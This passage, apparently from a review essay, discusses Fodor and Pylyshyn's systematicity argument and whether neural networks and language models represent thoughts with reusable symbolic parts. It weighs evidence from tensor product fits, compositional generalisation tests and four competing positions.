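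Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with a language of only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. If *a* is John, *b* is Mary and *R* is "loves", the argument goes as follows:

1. Every mind that can think *aRb* can also think *bRa*, and in general no mind has only some of the four thoughts.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind's architecture should imply it and not merely allow it.
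3. If a mind builds thoughts from *a*, *b* and *R* by the rule "any term, then *R*, then any term", whatever enables it to think *aRb* also enables it to think *bRa*.
4. If a mind stores each thought as an unanalysed whole, it could have any of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of these thoughts. Nothing explains why it has all four.
5. A network of units and weighted connections could work in either way, so being a network doesn't explain systematicity.
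6. Therefore, thoughts have reusable parts, and connectionism can at most explain how the brain implements them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that a list is probably the simplest way to store four sentences. But for a language with 1,000 names and 100 relations, a list needs 100 million entries, while the rule needs a vocabulary of only 1,100 words. Training on a large language may therefore favour reusable parts, but it doesn't guarantee them.

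Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to inference. A network with a separate unit for each premise could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". It could even make such inferences only from premises with an odd number of parts. People don't reason like this, and a model that did would not represent logical consequence consistently.

The first premise is about people, and it's an open question whether it also holds for a language model. The argument therefore can't establish that the model has symbols, though it shows why correct answers alone don't establish this either.

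### Whether the parts of a vector are really there

Smolensky accepted that thoughts have structure but replied that vectors can have it too, and that this structure affects what a network does. He proposed tensor products as the mechanism. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also pointed out that connectionists had often tried to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides.

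In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) reject Smolensky's reply. The written sentence "cats chase dogs" contains the word "cats", but a network that uses a tensor product holds only the sum of the contributions from "cats" and "dogs". They argue that parts that aren't present can't cause anything, so they can't explain the network's behaviour.

The parts aren't separately present in the total, but the network can still use them. A later layer could recover the subject of any sentence by unbinding, so the network's next step can depend on the subject. When McCoy and colleagues changed one part, the answer usually changed as predicted, which is ordinary causal evidence for this kind of dependence. The total can be split into parts in endless ways, but very few of these splits use vectors that also work for thousands of other sentences.

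The objection doesn't apply to text that a model writes while reasoning, where every digit is a separate token. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) suggests that a transformer that isn't symbolic can act as the processor of a symbolic system, with the text as its memory. In the paper's experiments, the language model T5 handled unfamiliar vocabulary much better when writing out a sequence than when classifying one.

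### Parts without systematicity

Compositional representation doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour, even in a symbolic system. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, describe an example from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A machine can write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but its program prevents it from writing the reversed sentences, such as "Mary loves John". The machine isn't systematic, even though each sentence consists of reusable words and its meaning depends on those words and their order.

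Aizawa concludes that both theories need an extra assumption, and compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus always appear close to the Sun. Ptolemy had to add an assumption to explain this, but it follows directly from Copernicus's model. Eponon and colleagues see techniques such as written reasoning as extra assumptions of the same kind, because nothing in a network's basic design requires systematic answers.

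Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the symbolic theory by saying that it makes systematicity the default. A grammar that allows only *a* in first place has to distinguish between kinds of term, so it is more complicated than one that treats all terms alike. This defence is reasonable, but it makes systematicity the simpler option for a symbolic system rather than a necessary one. If training favours simple solutions, systematicity could be the default for trained networks too.

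Aizawa's point also matters less for a particular model than for a theory of all minds. A particular model's weights are fixed, so a proof about them could in principle guarantee properties that the architecture alone does not.

### Behaviour and representation

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of systematicity that researchers often confuse. A model has *behavioural systematicity* if it can handle "Mary loves John" whenever it can handle "John loves Mary". It has *representational systematicity* if it encodes both sentences with the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most benchmarks test behaviour.

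Inferring a model's representations from its behaviour is risky whether it passes or fails a test. In one psychological test, some animals that seemed to understand "same" and "different" were only responding to how varied the items were. Conversely, a model may fail a test because it can't use the systematic representations it has. Vegner and colleagues cite a transformer whose hidden states contained the variables needed for a task, although the model didn't use them on unfamiliar combinations.

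Hadley proposed three levels of systematicity in 1994. A *weakly* systematic learner can handle new combinations if each word appears in a position it had in training. A *quasi-systematic* learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A *strongly* systematic learner can handle words in positions they never had in training. Strong systematicity is difficult to test in large language models because researchers rarely know everything in the training data. The combinations that McCoy and colleagues left out of their fit may have occurred in the models' training data, so their results are evidence of systematic representations but not of strong behavioural systematicity.

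In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a small transformer had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It learned artificial languages from a few examples, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the model on 100 new strings, varying which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51 strings and always wrong on 25. It had trained on operations that output two to eight discs, and it failed to learn to repeat a disc once or nine times.

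Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of operations that had also occurred in training, differing at most in the choice of words. The model was still right only 41% of the time on one of these languages, often confusing "twice" with "thrice".

These failures show that this network isn't fully systematic, but they are weak evidence about much larger models. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't test people on the new strings, although they expect people would do better.

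### Four positions

| Position | Evidence its defenders accept | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximation:** networks learn symbolic structure but realise it imperfectly | A symbolic formula that closely reproduces the hidden states and predicts the effects of edits | No such formula fits, or the network follows one exactly |
| **Description:** symbols describe the problem but not the mechanism | Behaviour shows which problem the network solves; only evidence about its internals can reveal the mechanism | Symbol-like parts inside the network that its answers depend on |
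| **Implementation:** networks merely implement a symbolic system | Reusable parts, and operations that depend on how those parts are arranged | Departures from the rules that help the network do its task |
| **Not yet shown:** no network has demonstrated human-like systematicity | Broad tests on inputs unlike the training data, or direct inspection of representations | A network that passes these tests without erratic errors |

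McCoy and colleagues defend the approximation view, which Smolensky called *limitivism* because networks would become exactly symbolic only in some limit. Their best argument is that edits to GPT-OSS usually worked, but not always. The edits should rarely have worked if the structure played no role, and always if the model were exactly symbolic. But the failures could also come from errors in the fitted vectors, which would make even an exactly symbolic network look approximate. The researchers also don't say whether the limit concerns training, network size, numerical precision or something else. The view would be easier to test if they specified the limit and checked whether failures became rarer as the network approached it.

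Fodor and Pylyshyn used an example about speed to object to approximate parts. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something slightly different in each premise, the conclusion might not follow. A threshold can solve this problem in a network, as it did in Gray's construction for exact Boolean rules. If every version of "slower than" falls on the same side of the threshold, later steps treat them the same. Approximate parts can therefore support exact inference, but only if the variation is smaller than the gap between the classes.

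*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues for the description view. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the *computational* level, which specifies the problem a system solves, and the *algorithmic* level, which specifies the steps and representations it uses. For example, aerodynamics explains why flight is possible, while feathers and muscles explain how a bird flies.

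Their best argument is that networks without built-in symbols now do what researchers once took as evidence of symbolic mechanisms. Even in GPT-2, an early language model, about 67% of generated sentences had a syntactic structure that appeared in no training sentence. Such behaviour therefore no longer favours a symbolic mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out. Griffiths and colleagues say that evidence from inside networks could still support symbols at the algorithmic level. R. Thomas McCoy, one of those colleagues, later led the tensor product experiments, which are evidence of this kind.

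*Systematicity redux* presents the argument for the implementation view as a dilemma. Connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, which makes it inadequate as a theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing a symbolic system, in which case it offers no alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks that implement symbolic systems. The second half of the dilemma is convincing only if the symbolic account leaves out nothing important. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from exact symbols may help networks combine rules with statistical patterns. They add that even an exact implementation could be easier to train and less sensitive to noise than a conventional program.

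Defenders of the "not yet shown" view can cite the failures of Lake and Baroni's network, but their best argument also applies to models that succeed. Researchers usually conclude that a model has learned a symbolic rule when it succeeds at a task the rule describes. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that this follows only if the model would have failed without the rule. For example, the rule "map any input to itself" mentions no particular input, but a model could seem to follow it by treating tokens with similar embeddings alike. This objection is less serious for the way GPT-OSS encodes a problem, because McCoy and colleagues tested the encoding directly with their edits. Those edits don't show which rule the model then uses to find the answer.

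### Tasks that are only partly systematic

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS on tasks that a simple program can solve. Ordinary language is less regular. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean he died but "the man kicked over the bucket" can't.

If a clean symbolic formula reproduces a model's behaviour on fully systematic tasks, we learn very little about how the model handles less systematic ones. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of its symbolic parts and a remainder. Replacing the state with the formula keeps the parts and discards the remainder. If the answers stay the same, the model didn't need the remainder for that task, but it may need it for another. The remainder can also be large, as it was in Zhang and McCoy's fits to language models' states.

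Two quite different networks could therefore pass the same test. One might apply exact rules and keep a list of exceptions, while the other might handle regular and exceptional cases with a single process, as the psychologist David Rumelhart proposed in a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote. On a task with no exceptions, the formula could fit both equally well.

An experiment with idioms could help distinguish between them. Researchers could fit the formula to literal sentences about kicking and buckets, replace a model's hidden states for "the old man kicked the bucket" with the formula's output, and ask the model whether the man is alive. If the model still answered that he was dead, its later layers could recover the idiom from the separate words, as a system of rules and exceptions would. If it instead took the sentence literally but still understood other sentences, the part of the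 original states that the formula left out must have carried the idiom.

The implementation view predicts the first result. The approximation view allows the second. McCoy and colleagues propose extending their formula to blends, in which one role holds a weighted mixture of fillers. If such a blend restored the idiom and edits to its weights had the predicted effects, the approximation view would extend to partly systematic language. The description view would gain support if no such formula worked, because the clean fit on arithmetic and code might then reflect the regularity of those tasks. The "not yet shown" view makes no prediction about idioms, and its defenders would still want to see how the model handled words in positions they had never occupied in training.
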